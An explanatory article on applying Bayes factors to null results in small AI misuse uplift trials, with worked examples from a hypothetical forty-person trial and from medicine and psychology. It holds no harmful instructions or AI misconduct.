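# Bayes factors for null results in small AI misuse uplift trials

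## Uplift trials, null results and Bayes factors

An uplift trial is an experiment that compares how well people do a task with and without access to an AI model. The organisers randomly assign participants to groups, called arms. The AI arm uses the model, usually a large language model, while the comparison arm attempts the same task without it, often with only ordinary web search (an internet-only arm). Uplift is the improvement due to the model, either more people finishing the task or better work from those who attempt it. In a misuse trial, the task stands in for part of something dangerous, such as planning the release of a pathogen or breaking into a computer network, and the organisers want to know how much the model would help someone who meant harm.

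Several misuse trials have found no statistically significant difference between the arms. How strongly such a result supports the conclusion that the model gives no uplift, if at all, depends on the size of the trial and on how large an uplift one had reason to expect. The Bayes factor measures the strength of that support.

### Why the trials exist, and why they are small

Developers and governments have cheaper ways to test a model, but these tend to leave out the person using it or the person doing without it. A benchmark, which is a fixed set of questions with known answers, measures what the model can produce by itself. Red-teaming, in which testers try to draw harmful output from a model, does put a person at the keyboard, but often with no comparison group, so nobody can tell what the tester would have managed alone. An uplift trial has both. Paskov, Wei and colleagues (2026), in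 *RCTs & Human Uplift Studies*, interviewed 16 people who had run such studies, and they describe decision-makers who increasingly rely on the results when they settle how to deploy and govern advanced models. (An RCT is a randomised controlled trial.)

"Uplift" has no settled definition. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026), a proposed standard for the field, collects several. Researchers at RAND, an American policy institute, count any gain in human performance from access to AI. The UK government's AI Safety Institute applies the term to bad actors and harmful real-world tasks. OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, has used it for gains from one model version to the next, which involves no human comparison. For misuse trials, the relevant quantity is how much better a person with the model performs than a similar person without it.

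The 16 studies that Paskov and colleagues discussed with their interviewees ranged from under 20 participants to nearly 5,000. The median was 110, or about 55 per arm in a two-arm design. Seven of the 16 dealt with misuse. The misuse trials with null results that have drawn attention, from OpenAI, RAND, Meta and the research group Active Site, each enrolled fewer than 200 people.

Uplift trials are small partly because specialists are expensive. One interviewee who studied AI in legal work recruited law students because practising lawyers' time cost too much. Real attackers will not sign up, so researchers look for stand-ins with suitable skills, and some prefer a small, carefully chosen group that will stay to the end. Rerunning a trial when a new model comes out is also harder than rerunning a benchmark, because it requires recruiting new participants.

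Long tasks make this worse. A participant who spends weeks on a laboratory procedure needs weeks of supervision and equipment, and a longer study gives people in the comparison arm more chances to consult a chatbot secretly and the developer more chances to change the model partway through. Small trials would matter less if outsiders could pool them, but three of the 16 studies were never expected to be made public, for proprietary or security reasons, and the published ones often omit details needed to pool them carefully.

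### What "not significant" states

Suppose more people succeed in the AI arm than in the internet-only arm. Chance alone might have produced the gap, because random assignment may have happened to put the abler people in the AI arm. The p-value is the probability of a gap at least as large as the observed one if the model made no difference. By convention, researchers call a result statistically significant if the p-value is below 0.05 and null otherwise. The 0.05 threshold is arbitrary, as *Dealing with insufficient research evidence*, a guide for health policymakers, points out.

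A null result means that the data are unsurprising if there is no uplift, but they may be just as unsurprising if there is considerable uplift. The calculation of a p-value doesn't involve the probability of the data if the model helps. A p-value can therefore be evidence against the hypothesis of no effect but never for it, as Halsey (2025) advises biologists in *Saying 'no' with confidence*. Defenders of significance testing agree. *Statistical significance and its critics*, a 2022 article defending the method, treats the step from "not significant" to "no effect" as a well-known fallacy, because a test may have had little ability to detect an effect.

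The classic warning against calling non-significant trials "negative" is Altman and Bland's *Absence of evidence is not evidence of absence* (1995). Their example was a trial that compared a drug, octreotide, with an injection procedure for bleeding veins. A calculation had suggested that the researchers needed 1,800 patients, but they enrolled 100. They found no significant difference and concluded that the two treatments were equally effective, although their confidence interval (the range of differences reasonably compatible with the data) extended to 20 percentage points. Even if the difference the trial's designers cared about was real, the trial had only a 5% chance of producing a significant result.

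That last figure is the trial's power: the probability of a significant result if an effect of a stated size exists. A trial can therefore have high power to detect a huge uplift but very little to detect a modest one. Pawel, Heyard and colleagues (2023) note in *Replication of null results* that a study with the customary 80% power will still return a null result 20% of the time when the assumed effect exists.

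The significance level and power of a test determine how informative a null result is. A test at the 5% level gives a null result 95% of the time if there is no effect, and 20% of the time if the assumed effect is real and power is 80%. A null result is then 95/20, or 4.75, times as probable without the effect as with it, which is some evidence for its absence. In the octreotide trial both probabilities are 95%, so the ratio is 1, and the lack of significance alone was no evidence for or against the difference the doctors had set out to find.

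Misreading a null result can have serious consequences. Altman and Bland describe the trials of clot-dropping drugs, mostly streptokinase, given after a heart attack. Only five of 24 reached significance, yet the pooled data showed a 22% reduction in deaths, and the drug's value went unrecognised for a long time. They add that where public health is at stake, we should ask whether absence of evidence justifies doing nothing, and AI misuse is such a case. The misreading has persisted despite their warning. *Reporting and interpreting non-significant results in animal cognition research*, a survey of abstracts in one field, found 278 claims based on non-significant tests, and 174 of them (63%) asserted that there was no effect.

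### The Bayes factor

The ratio of 4.75 above is a crude Bayes factor. It is crude because it uses only the fact that the result fell on one side of a line, and discards the size of the gap that the researchers observed. The full version uses all of the data and compares two hypotheses. The no-uplift hypothesis (H0) is the claim that the model gives no uplift, or none large enough to matter. The uplift hypothesis (H1) is the claim that it does, with a stated range of plausible sizes. The Bayes factor is

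BF01 = (probability of the data if H0 is true) ÷ (probability of the data if H1 is true)

A value above 1 favours no uplift and a value below 1 favours uplift. A value near 1 means the data hardly favour either hypothesis. Both hypotheses concern the trial's own task, model and kind of participant. One of Paskov and colleagues' interviewees stressed that finding no uplift on one pathway to harm does not rule out the pathways nobody studied.

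The denominator of the Bayes factor is the probability of the data if the model gives uplift. This probability depends on the size of the uplift, since a small uplift would tend to produce different results from a large one. To calculate it, one gives each possible size a weight before seeing the data, works out how probable the data are at each size, and takes the weighted average. These weights are the effect prior.

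Suppose the data from a hypothetical trial have probability 0.12 if there is no uplift, 0.10 if the uplift is small and 0.02 if it is large. If H1 gives small and large uplift equal weight, the average probability of the data under H1 is 0.06 and BF01 is 2. If H1 makes large uplift four times as likely as small, the average is 0.036 and BF01 is about 3.3. Reversing those weights gives an average of 0.084 and a BF01 of about 1.4. The same data are therefore stronger evidence of no uplift for someone who expected any uplift to be large than for someone who expected it to be small.

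A trial's Bayes factor therefore depends on the effect prior, sometimes heavily. In *A Fully Specified Bayes Factor Range for Hypothesis Testing and Sensitivity Analysis* (2026), which applies the method to case studies in social science, the same evidence yields a Bayes factor of 20.67 when every value allowed by the rival hypothesis gets equal weight, and 2.73 under the least favourable weights. Pawel and colleagues call the choice of effect under H1 the main challenge with the method. They recommend that people who know the subject choose it before the data come in, then report how the result changes under other choices.

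They applied the method to 15 results that a large replication project in cancer biology had treated as null, and to the project's repeats of those studies. In 11 of the 15 pairs, both the original and the repeat were non-significant, which the project had counted as successful replication. One pair had three observations in each study, and its Bayes factors were 1/1.1 and 1/1.8, close to 1 and if anything leaning towards an effect. Another had 34 observations in the original and 61 in the repeat, and its Bayes factors were 5 and 4.1 in favour of no effect. It was the only one of the 15 pairs with a BF01 above 3 in both studies. A significance test doesn't distinguish between these two pairs.

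A Bayes factor changes a belief by multiplication. Odds are a probability divided by its complement, so a 50% probability is odds of 1 to 1, and 75% is odds of 3 to 1. The rule is

posterior odds of H0 = prior odds of H0 × BF01

where the prior odds are the odds before the trial and the posterior odds are those after it. Take someone who thinks it equally likely that a model does and does not give uplift, and a trial with a BF01 of 3. The odds go from 1 to 1 to 3 to 1, and the probability of no uplift rises from 50% to 75%. Someone who began at 20% holds prior odds of 1 to 4; the same trial takes these to 3 to 4, or about 43%, and this person still thinks uplift more likely than not. *Using evidence to make decisions* (2020) makes the general point that a Bayes factor records only what the data contribute and leaves out both the prior odds and the context of the decision.

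### Two priors that are easy to confuse

The calculation involves two separate judgements. The prior probability of uplift is how likely it is, before the trial, that the model helps at all. The effect prior describes how large the help would be if there is any. The Bayes factor depends on the effect prior but not on the prior probability of uplift, which enters only through the prior odds. A person can consistently think that uplift is very unlikely and that, if it exists, it must be large.

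Harold Jeffreys, the Cambridge geophysicist who invented the method, built it around this separation. He developed the test in papers of 1935 and 1936 and a book of 1939. Jeffreys (1935), in *Some Tests of Significance, Treated by the Theory of Probability*, objected to calling a difference significant once it passed a "rather arbitrary" multiple of its standard error (the typical distance between an estimate and the truth). Much later he described his idea as putting half the probability on an effect of zero (the prior probability) and spreading the other half over the possible values (the effect prior). Etz and Wagenmakers (2015), in *J. B. S. Haldane’s Contribution to the Bayes Factor Hypothesis Test*, trace the name "Bayes factor" to the statistician I. J. Good, who credited the codebreaker Alan Turing with the term "factor". They also argue that the biologist Haldane reached the same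 structure in a 1932 paper, whose example is useful because it uses quite different numbers for the two judgements.

Haldane considered two genes in a species of primrose with twelve pairs of chromosomes. Under H0, the genes lie on different chromosomes and should separate in half of the offspring. Two genes picked at random have an 11/12 chance of lying on different chromosomes, so that is the prior probability of H0. Genes on the same chromosome separate less often, at some rate between zero and a half. Haldane took every rate in that range to be about equally likely, and this is the effect prior. He then imagined 400 seedlings, of which 160 showed separation where about 200 would be expected under H0, and arrived at a probability of 0.028 for H0.

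He did not state a Bayes factor, but one can be calculated from his figures. Without the prior probabilities of 11/12 and 1/12, the data are roughly 390 times more probable if the genes share a chromosome than if they do not. This factor changes the odds on H0 from 11 to 1 to about 1 to 35, which is the 0.028. A botanist with some other reason to suspect that the genes were neighbours would start from different prior odds and reach different posterior odds, but the factor would still be 390. To change it, one would have to dispute the assumption that all rates below a half were equally likely.

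### Zero uplift and negligible uplift

H0 can state either that uplift is exactly zero (the point version) or that it is below the smallest uplift that would change a safety decision, called meaningful uplift here (the interval version).

The point version of the null, an effect of exactly zero, is hard to believe. *Nonsignificance misinterpreted as an effect's absence in psychology* repeats an old argument that true effects are hardly ever exactly zero, and that larger samples would probably have made most non-significant effects significant. It would be odd if a tool that answers questions made no difference at all to people looking for answers. Safety decisions also don't depend on whether the effect is exactly zero. A model that raises the success rate on some task from 10% to 10.1% strictly speaking gives uplift, but nobody would withhold it for that.

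People use the point version mainly because it is simple and, in a small trial, gives almost the same result. If a trial's standard error is 15 percentage points, the data are about equally probable whether the true uplift is zero or two points, so a Bayes factor for "exactly zero" closely approximates one for "under two points". The two versions can give different answers when trials are large. In the cancer data that Pawel and colleagues reanalysed, one original paper had 514 observations and its repeat 1,153. Three of the paper's effects were clearly different from zero but well inside a range that could be called negligible. In such cases, a Bayes factor against exact zero favours an effect, while equivalence testing, which tests whether the effect lies within a chosen interval, favours its practical absence.

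The interval version requires researchers to decide how large an effect must be to count as meaningful. Because H0 now covers a range of small effect sizes, it also needs weights, and the numerator of the ratio becomes a weighted average like the denominator. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* advises researchers to fix a threshold of practical significance before they analyse the data. A generous enough threshold chosen afterwards can turn almost any null result into a finding of no meaningful uplift.

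### The verbal scale

Statisticians commonly describe Bayes factors with verbal labels, and most labeling schemes descend from Jeffreys. He set his boundaries at powers of the square root of ten (about 3.2, 10, 32 and 100), which later writers rounded. *Bayesian inference for psychology. Part II* gives the labels used in JASP, a free statistics program. These labels follow Lee and Wagenmakers's revision of Jeffreys's wording.

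| Bayes factor | Jeffreys's label | Label in JASP |
|---|---|---|
| 1 to 3 | not worth more than a bare mention | anecdotal |
| 3 to 10 | substantial | moderate |
| 10 to 30 | strong | strong |
| 30 to 100 | very strong | very strong |
| above 100 | decisive | extreme |

A BF01 of 1 to 3 is weak evidence for the null, 3 to 10 is moderate and above 10 is strong. Below 1, the same scale applies to the reciprocal, so a BF01 of 1/5 is moderate evidence for uplift.

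The boundaries are conventions, like the 5% significance threshold. Bayes factors of 2.5 and 3.5 are nearly equal as evidence, but they get different labels because the boundary is at 3. Another common scale, from Kass and Raftery (1995), starts "strong" at 20. *How to Measure Evidence and Its Strength* (2023) finds no good argument for Jeffreys's scale and questions whether the same Bayes factor means the same strength of evidence in very different settings. *Bayesian alternatives for common null-hypothesis significance tests in psychiatry* argues that no rigid scheme can suit every research context, since an implausible claim should need more evidence than a plausible one.

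Jeffreys's labels make evidence sound stronger than he judged it to be. A Bayes factor of 5.33 falls in his "substantial" band, yet *Redefine Statistical Significance Part V*, a post on the statisticians' blog Bayesian Spectacles, quotes him as saying that such odds would interest a gambler but are "hardly worth more than a passing mention in a scientific paper".

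## A constructed trial of forty people

Suppose an organisation recruits forty biology students and gives each a day to write a plan for a harmless laboratory procedure that stands in for a dangerous one. It randomly assigns twenty to an AI arm and twenty to an internet-only arm. Graders who don't know which arm a plan came from score it from 0 to 10. The internet-only arm averages 5.0 points and the AI arm 5.2. In both arms the scores have a standard deviation of 2 points, so about two-thirds of the plans fall within 2 points of their arm's average.

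This trial is hypothetical. Its numbers are round so that readers can check the steps with a pocket calculator, and all its Bayes factors follow from those numbers by arithmetic.

The observed difference, d, is 0.2 points. The average of each arm has a variance of 2²/20, or 0.2, where 2 is the standard deviation of the noise and 20 is the number of people in the arm. The variance of the difference is the sum of the two, 0.4, so the standard error of the difference, s, is √0.4, or about 0.63 points. The observed difference is about a third of its standard error, and the p-value is about 0.75. The 95% confidence interval runs from about −1.0 to 1.4 points. An abstract would report no significant uplift, and some readers would take that to mean no uplift.

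### One size of uplift

The Bayes factor is easiest to compute when the uplift hypothesis specifies a single effect size. Let H1 be the claim that the model adds exactly 1 point. Over repeated trials of this kind, the observed differences would form a bell curve with a standard deviation of 0.63, centred on 0 if H0 is true and on 1 if H1 is true. Since d can take any value, the "probability of the data" means the height of each curve at the observed difference, 0.2. The heights are 0.600 under H0 and 0.283 under H1, so BF01 is 0.600/0.283, or about 2.1.

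There is a shortcut. The height at d of a bell curve centred on m is a constant times exp[−(d − m)²/(2s²)]. When one curve is divided by the other the constants cancel, and what remains is

BF01 = exp[ m(m − 2d) / (2s²) ]

With d = 0.2 and s² = 0.4, the exponent for an uplift of m points is m(m − 0.4)/0.8. An uplift of 0.6 gives an exponent of 0.15 and a BF01 of 1.2, an uplift of 1 gives 0.75 and 2.1, and an uplift of 2 gives 4 and 55.

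A trial of forty people can therefore barely distinguish no uplift from an uplift of 0.6 points, though it is quite good at ruling out an uplift of 2 points. Someone who gave H0 a 50% probability before the trial would give it 54% afterward if the alternative were a 0.6-point uplift, 68% if it were 1 point and 98% if it were 2. A 2-point uplift would be large, equal to a full standard deviation of the scores and enough to lift the average student above 84% of the internet-only arm. The null result is reassuring if that is the only uplift anyone worries about.

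The factor (m − 2d) is zero, and BF01 equals 1, when the proposed uplift is exactly twice the observed difference, because the observed difference then lies midway between the two predictions. The data favour no uplift over any uplift above 0.4 points, and slightly favour an uplift below 0.4 over none.

### A range of sizes

H1 normally covers a range of uplifts, because hardly anyone believes that a model adds either exactly 1 point or nothing. The effect prior weights the values in that range. A convenient choice is a normal distribution with mean m, the most plausible uplift, and standard deviation t, which describes how far the true uplift might lie from m.

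The derivation takes only one more step. If H1 is true, the observed difference is the true uplift plus sampling error. The true uplift varies around m with variance t², and the error varies around 0 with variance s². The observed difference then follows a normal distribution with mean m and variance s² + t². Under H0 it has mean 0 and variance s². Dividing the first height into the second gives

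BF01 = √(1 + t²/s²) × exp[ −d²/(2s²) + (d − m)²/(2(s² + t²)) ]

Setting t to zero gives the formula for a single size. Pawel and colleagues print the general version with a few lines of computer code, though they use s for the spread of the prior.

The exponential compares how close the observed difference lies to the centre of each prediction, in units of that prediction's own spread. The square root penalises vagueness, because a hypothesis that allows a wide range of outcomes must give each one less probability, and so gains less support when one of them occurs. Physicists and statisticians call the reciprocal of this penalty the Ockham factor, after the principle of preferring the simpler explanation.

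With a prior centred on zero and a standard deviation of 1 point, the square root term is √(1 + 1/0.4) = 1.87 and the exponential term is exp(−0.05 + 0.014) = 0.965. BF01 is their product, 1.8. It is 1.25 if the prior's standard deviation is 0.5 points and 3.2 if it is 2 points.

| Uplift hypothesis | BF01 |
|---|---|
| exactly 0.6 points | 1.2 |
| exactly 1 point | 2.1 |
| exactly 2 points | 55 |
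| normal, centred on 0, SD 0.5 | 1.25 |
| normal, centred on 0, SD 1 | 1.8 |
| normal, centred on 0, SD 2 | 3.2 |
| normal, centred on 1, SD 0.5 | 2.0 |

The spread-out priors give less extreme Bayes factors than the fixed uplift of 2 points because they put much of their weight near zero, where H1 and H0 make almost the same prediction. Under a prior with a standard deviation of 2, a 2-point uplift is plausible, but smaller uplifts are more plausible, and the trial can't exclude them.

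Two simplifications in the formula matter little in this trial. First, H0 is an uplift of exactly zero. If H0 instead spreads its weight evenly over everything within 0.2 points of zero, the 2.12 for a 1-point uplift becomes 2.09. Second, the formula treats the standard deviation of the scores as known, although it is estimated from the same forty people. Dienes (2014), in *Using Bayes to get the most out of non-significant results*, a tutorial for psychologists, considers this acceptable above 30 degrees of freedom (df), and this trial has 38, the number of participants minus two. Below 30, he multiplies the standard error by 1 + 20/df². With ten people per arm, this would increase the standard error by 6% and lower a BF01 of 1.46 to 1.39.

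### Noise and numbers

The noise in the scores and the number of participants affect the Bayes factor through the standard error. The following results hold the observed difference at 0.2 points and the rival hypothesis at a 1-point uplift.

| Participants per arm | SD of scores | Standard error | p-value | BF01 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 1 | 0.32 | 0.53 | 20 |
| 20 | 2 | 0.63 | 0.75 | 2.1 |
| 20 | 3 | 0.95 | 0.83 | 1.4 |
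| 10 | 2 | 0.89 | 0.82 | 1.5 |
| 100 | 2 | 0.28 | 0.48 | 43 |

For a single named uplift, the logarithm of BF01 is proportional to the number of participants and inversely proportional to the variance of the scores. Halving the standard deviation therefore has the same effect as quadrupling the number of participants, so eighty per arm with a standard deviation of 2 would also give a BF01 of 20. Where specialists are expensive, a second grader or a longer, more reliable test may produce an informative null result more cheaply than extra recruits would. Recruiting people of very similar ability also reduces the variance, but the result then covers a narrower group of potential attackers.

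Treating a high p-value as evidence of no effect would rank the trials in the table backwards. The noisiest trial has the highest p-value, 0.83, but gives the weakest evidence for no uplift, while the trial with a hundred people per arm has the lowest, 0.48, and gives the strongest. Dienes also uses examples to show that a very high p-value may only mean that the standard error is large. The difference is 0.2 points in every row, but if the true uplift were 1 point, that result would be more surprising in a less noisy trial.

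The table shows what a 0.2-point difference would mean in different kinds of trial, not what a larger trial would find. If the model's true uplift is 1 point, a trial with a hundred people per arm would probably observe a difference near 1, and its Bayes factor would strongly favour uplift. Adding participants moves the evidence towards whichever hypothesis is true. A later section covers how many participants a trial needs for a null result to count as evidence.

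### What "p above 0.05" is worth by itself

Sometimes a paper or a press report gives only the information that a result was not significant. This bare fact has a Bayes factor of its own. The ratio of 4.75 worked out earlier was the value for a test with 80% power, and for any other power the same division gives

BF01 of a bare null result = 0.95 / (1 − power)

In *Rejection Odds and Rejection Ratios*, Bayarri, Benjamin and colleagues (2015) derive the corresponding ratio for significant results, power divided by 0.05. They recommend that researchers report it when presenting a design.

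In the constructed trial, an ordinary t-test has 34% power to detect a 1-point uplift. Knowing only that the result is non-significant then gives a Bayes factor of 0.95/0.66, or about 1.4, in favor of no uplift. At 90% power, the Bayes factor would be 9.5. Even in a well-designed trial, non-significance alone can't provide strong evidence of no uplift (a Bayes factor above 10) unless power exceeds 90.5%.

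Many small trials fall far below that. Bayarri and colleagues calculate the power to detect an effect of 0.21 standard deviations, which they take as typical for social psychology and which would be about 0.4 points on the constructed trial's scale. Power is 16% with 20 people per group, 28% with 50 and 44% with 100, and reaching 80% takes 280 per group. For null results, the Bayes factors at the first three sizes are only 1.1, 1.3 and 1.7.

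The power calculation belongs to the design stage. Once the data are in, using the observed difference can change the answer a good deal. The trial has 87% power to detect a 2-point uplift, so knowing only that the result was not significant gives a Bayes factor of about 7 in favor of no uplift. The observed difference of 0.2 points gives a Bayes factor of 55. The label "not significant" also covers differences of 0.9 or 1.2 points, which would be much weaker evidence against a 2-point uplift.

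A vaccine trial in Thailand, which Bayarri and colleagues analyse, shows the same gap for a significant result. Among its 16,395 participants, 51 in the vaccine group and 74 in the placebo group contracted HIV. The test had 45% power, so before the data came in, a significant result would have favoured an effect by 9 to 1. The observed difference was 2.06 standard errors. With the prior implied by the study team's planning, the data favoured an effect by only 4 to 1, and no prior could have raised that ratio above 8.35 to 1.

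A trial's power also doesn't show how informative its null result turned out to be. *Four reasons to prefer Bayesian analyses over significance testing* (Dienes and Mclatchie, 2017) gives two examples from a set of repeated psychology experiments. In the first, people recalled something unethical they had done and then judged how bright a room was. The original study found an effect of 13.3 watts. The repeat had 121 participants and more than 90% power to detect an effect of that size, but found a non-significant 5.5 watts, close to halfway between zero and the original figure. The Bayes factor was 0.97, which is no evidence either way. The second, a repeat of a study on priming and mathematics scores, had only 24% power. Its difference was 4 percentage points in the wrong direction, which gave a Bayes factor of about 3 in favour of no effect.

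### Two null results that point opposite ways

Now suppose that the AI arm of the constructed trial had averaged 6.0 instead of 5.2. The difference is then 1 point and the p-value about 0.11, so the result is again null. Against an uplift of 1 point, the formula gives a BF01 of exp[1 × (1 − 2)/0.8], or 0.29, which is 3.5 to 1 in favour of uplift. An abstract could describe both trials with the same sentence, even though the original trial's BF01 of 2.1 favours no uplift.

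The significance test treats them alike because, in a trial of this size, any difference below about 1.24 points is a null result. But a difference is evidence for a 1-point uplift if it is above half a point, and evidence against it if it is below. Observed differences between 0.5 and 1.24 points are therefore non-significant but favour the uplift, by more than 6 to 1 at the upper end.

Such results would be common if the model truly added 1 point. About two in three trials of this size would miss significance, and in about two-thirds of those the observed difference would exceed half a point. Most null results from small trials would then be mild evidence for uplift, and someone who read them all as evidence of safety would be wrong more often than someone who ignored them.

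A similar pattern appears in published research on addiction treatment. *Using Bayes factors for testing hypotheses about intervention effectiveness in addictions research* covers 12 studies that reported 55 non-significant effects. Eleven had a Bayes factor of at least 3 in favour of no effect, and two had one of at least 3 in favour of an effect. The other 42 were inconclusive: 26 leaned towards an effect, 12 leaned towards none and four were neutral. Taking a non-significant result as evidence that the treatment did nothing would have been justified in about a fifth of the cases.

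### A wide enough prior always favours no uplift

In the table of priors above, BF01 rises from 1.25 to 1.8 to 3.2 as the zero-centred prior widens. It reaches 15 with a standard deviation of 10 points and 150 with a standard deviation of 100 points. These last two priors are absurd, since the score only runs from 0 to 10 and no uplift could exceed 10 points. Even so, a wide enough prior would make the results from the same forty students "decisive" evidence of no uplift.

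This is one form of the Jeffreys–Lindley effect, also called the Jeffreys–Lindley paradox. Villa and Walker (2015), in *On the Mathematics of the Jeffreys-Lindley Paradox*, state it in terms of belief: as the variance of the prior under H1 goes to infinity, the posterior probability of H0 goes to one. The reason is the penalty for vagueness. A prior spread over thousands of points leaves almost no weight on the few points near the observed difference, so H1 predicts the data badly wherever they fall. When t is much larger than s, the formula for a zero-centred prior reduces to approximately

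BF01 ≈ (t/s) × exp[ −d²/(2s²) ]

and doubling the width of the prior doubles the Bayes factor.

This applies even when the result is significant. The table adds a third version of the trial, in which the difference is 1.4 points and the p-value is about 0.03.

| SD of zero-centred prior | d = 0.2 (p ≈ 0.75) | d = 1.0 (p ≈ 0.11) | d = 1.4 (p ≈ 0.03) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 points | 1.25 | 0.79 | 0.50 |
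| 1 point | 1.8 | 0.77 | 0.33 |
| 2 points | 3.2 | 1.1 | 0.36 |
| 10 points | 15 | 4.6 | 1.4 |
| 100 points | 150 | 45 | 14 |

The 1.4-point result favours uplift by 3 to 1 with a prior of 1 point, but favours no uplift by 14 to 1 with a prior of 100 points.

The effect has two forms, one involving sample size and the other the width of the prior. Cousins (2013), in *The Jeffreys-Lindley Paradox and Discovery Criteria in High Energy Physics*, recounts that the statistician Dennis Lindley presented the first in 1957. If the p-value stays fixed at some small value while the trial grows, the Bayes factor eventually favours H0, because s shrinks while t stays the same. M. S. Bartlett pointed out in the same year that Lindley had left out the width of the prior, which enters the Bayes factor directly and makes the result much more arbitrary. *On the Jeffreys-Lindley's paradox* (2013) shows that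 the two forms are mathematically equivalent, since only the ratio of t to s matters. It argues that the second is a reason never to use an infinitely wide prior to test whether an effect is zero.

The sample-size form is rare and arises in large studies. Velidi, Kalaria and colleagues (2025), in *Generalized Jeffreys's Approximate Objective Bayes Factor*, rescored 71,126 results from the American register of clinical trials. In 487 of them the p-value was below 0.05 but the Bayes factor favoured H0 by more than 3 to 1, mostly in large samples where the effects could be negligible. With a prior standard deviation of 1 point, a constructed trial with a p-value of exactly 0.05 would need well over 200 people per arm before its Bayes factor favoured no uplift. No misuse trial with a published null result is that large.

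The prior-width form, by contrast, can affect a trial of any size and can arise by accident. Velidi and colleagues rescored the register with a one-line formula that needs only the p-value and the total number of participants, n. For a single effect, the formula is √n × exp[−½ × (n − 1)/n × z²], where z is the difference between groups divided by its standard error. With 40 people and a p-value of 0.75, it gives a BF01 of 6.0, usually labeled "moderate" evidence of no uplift. But the formula implicitly assumes a prior on the effect that carries as much information as one participant. In the constructed trial, this prior has a standard deviation of 4 points, twice that of the scores.

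A standard prior is sensible for surveying tens of thousands of unrelated results, since nobody could tailor one to each. In a misuse trial, it means that uplifts of about 4 points are ordinary under H1. Someone who expects any uplift to be about 1 point will get a BF01 near 2 instead of 6.

### "Any answer you like"

Critics of Bayes factors consider this dependence on the effect prior a fatal objection, because an analyst who chooses the prior can choose the result. *The Bayes Factor Reversal Paradox* (2025) proves for one common model that the scale of the prior can change which hypothesis the evidence favours, as well as how strongly. This happens in the middle column of the table, where a null result with a difference of 1 point slightly favours uplift if the prior has a standard deviation of 1 point, but favours no uplift by 4.6 to 1 if the standard deviation is 10 points.

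The Bayes factor depends on the prior width t at any sample size. Cousins notes that this surprises people who know Bayesian methods from estimation, where the prior's influence usually fades as observations accumulate. He reports that statisticians don't agree on how to resolve the paradox, or even on how much it matters for scientific communication.

A Bayes factor reported without its prior is close to meaningless. In the constructed trial, the data favour no uplift by 15 to 1, but only under a prior that nobody could defend. The data fit an uplift of exactly 0.2 points better than any other, and even against that hypothesis BF01 is 0.95. Every other prior gives a higher value. So no choice of prior can turn the 0.2-point result into evidence for uplift worth mentioning, while a careless or motivated choice can inflate the evidence against uplift without limit. A flat result from a small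 trial is therefore worth checking for a prior that was too wide or put its weight on uplifts that were too large.

Dienes and Mclatchie reply that different priors are different hypotheses, and should get different answers. They use a study in which people made milder moral judgements after washing their hands. A repeat with 126 participants had more than 99% power to detect the original effect of 1.11 points on a seven-point scale, and found a difference of 0.15. If the prior gives equal weight to every difference the scale allows, from 0 to 6 points, the data favour no effect by about 11 to 1. If the prior is scaled to the effect that the original study claimed, the figure is about 2.7 to 1. Both figures are correct, but only the second concerns the original claim. The first compares no effect with a hypothesis in which a shift of 5 or 6 points is as likely as a small one.

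In the constructed trial, the Bayes factor also depends on the prior. BF01 is 9.6 with an even prior from 0 to 10 points, and 1.5 with a prior that favours small uplifts, with a typical size of 1 point. The argument is then about which uplifts are worth testing, which is a better question but one that someone must still decide. For a safety decision, the choice should depend on the decision itself and on what is known about the task.

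### Where the prior should come from

Dienes allows several sources for the size of a plausible effect but forbids using the observed difference itself. Setting the expected uplift to 0.2 points because the trial found 0.2 would use the data twice.

The design of a trial can supply an upper limit for the prior. Dienes gives the example of testing whether imagining a golf swing for 15 minutes a day improves it. The benefit can hardly exceed that of 15 minutes of real practice, so a group that really practises would supply the limit. In the constructed trial, the internet-only arm averages 5 points out of 10, so no model could add more than 5. An even prior from 0 to 5 gives a BF01 of 4.8. That limit is logical but generous, since it allows for the model raising every student to a perfect score. A trial that also had trained laboratory staff write plans could use the gap between their average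 and that of the internet-only arm as a tighter limit. If the staff averaged 7 points, an even prior from 0 to 2 would be reasonable, and BF01 would be 1.9.

Earlier results, such as the uplift a previous model gave on the same task, are another source, but they need to be adjusted downward. Bayarri and colleagues warn against taking expected effects straight from reviews of published studies. Studies that found nothing often stay unpublished, and the significant ones among small studies overstate the effect, because only an overestimate could have reached significance. In a misuse trial with a null result, an inflated expectation makes H1 predict large differences, so a small observed difference looks like strong evidence of no uplift. Bayarri and colleagues advise researchers to err on the side of expecting too small an effect, which here is also the cautious choice for safety.

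A third possibility is to ask experts for forecasts before the trial, as the Active Site trial did. Where a policy has fixed a meaningful uplift in advance, that number can serve as the alternative to H0, since the decision depends on it. *Workflow Techniques for the Robust Use of Bayes Factors* (2021) cautions that a prior centred on a specific non-zero value tests a very specific claim, comparing that effect size with no effect. If the policy threshold is 2 points, the 55 to 1 result from the constructed trial makes exactly the comparison needed for the policy decision. It does not test for a 0.6-point uplift, and the people who set the threshold should know that.

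The analyst should record the choice of prior, whatever its source, in a document that predates the data. Dienes adds that openness is itself a safeguard, because the assumptions behind a Bayes factor are public and anyone can dispute them. That holds only if the analyst states the prior in the units of the task, so that a microbiologist can see that "a standard deviation of 4 points" implies an implausibly helpful chatbot.

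### Putting the weight where the harm is

A normal prior centred on zero puts half its weight on the model making people worse at the task. This can happen, for example when a chatbot leads a novice to spend hours on an approach that doesn't work. But an organisation that fears misuse isn't worried about that, so the uplift hypothesis in a misuse trial should normally cover only positive effects.

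The simplest way to do this is the half-normal distribution, which is a zero-centred normal with the negative side removed and the positive side doubled. Dienes and Mclatchie use it as their standard choice, with its standard deviation set to the expected effect, so that small effects are the most plausible and anything beyond about twice the expected size is unlikely. The Bayes factor for a half-normal prior is the one for a zero-centred normal prior divided by twice the probability that a standard normal variable falls below d × t/(s × √(s² + t²)).

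For the constructed trial with t = 1, that probability is 0.605 and BF01 falls from 1.8 to 1.5. With t = 2, BF01 falls from 3.2 to 2.6. These drops are modest, and they occur because the observed difference was slightly positive, while the two-sided prior put half its weight on negative uplifts that fit the data poorly. If the AI arm had scored 0.2 points lower than the internet-only arm, the one-sided prior would have raised BF01 from 1.8 to 2.3, because a negative difference is stronger evidence against a hypothesis that allows only positive uplift. For the 1-point difference, the one-sided prior raises the Bayes factor in favor of uplift from 1.3 to about 2.4.

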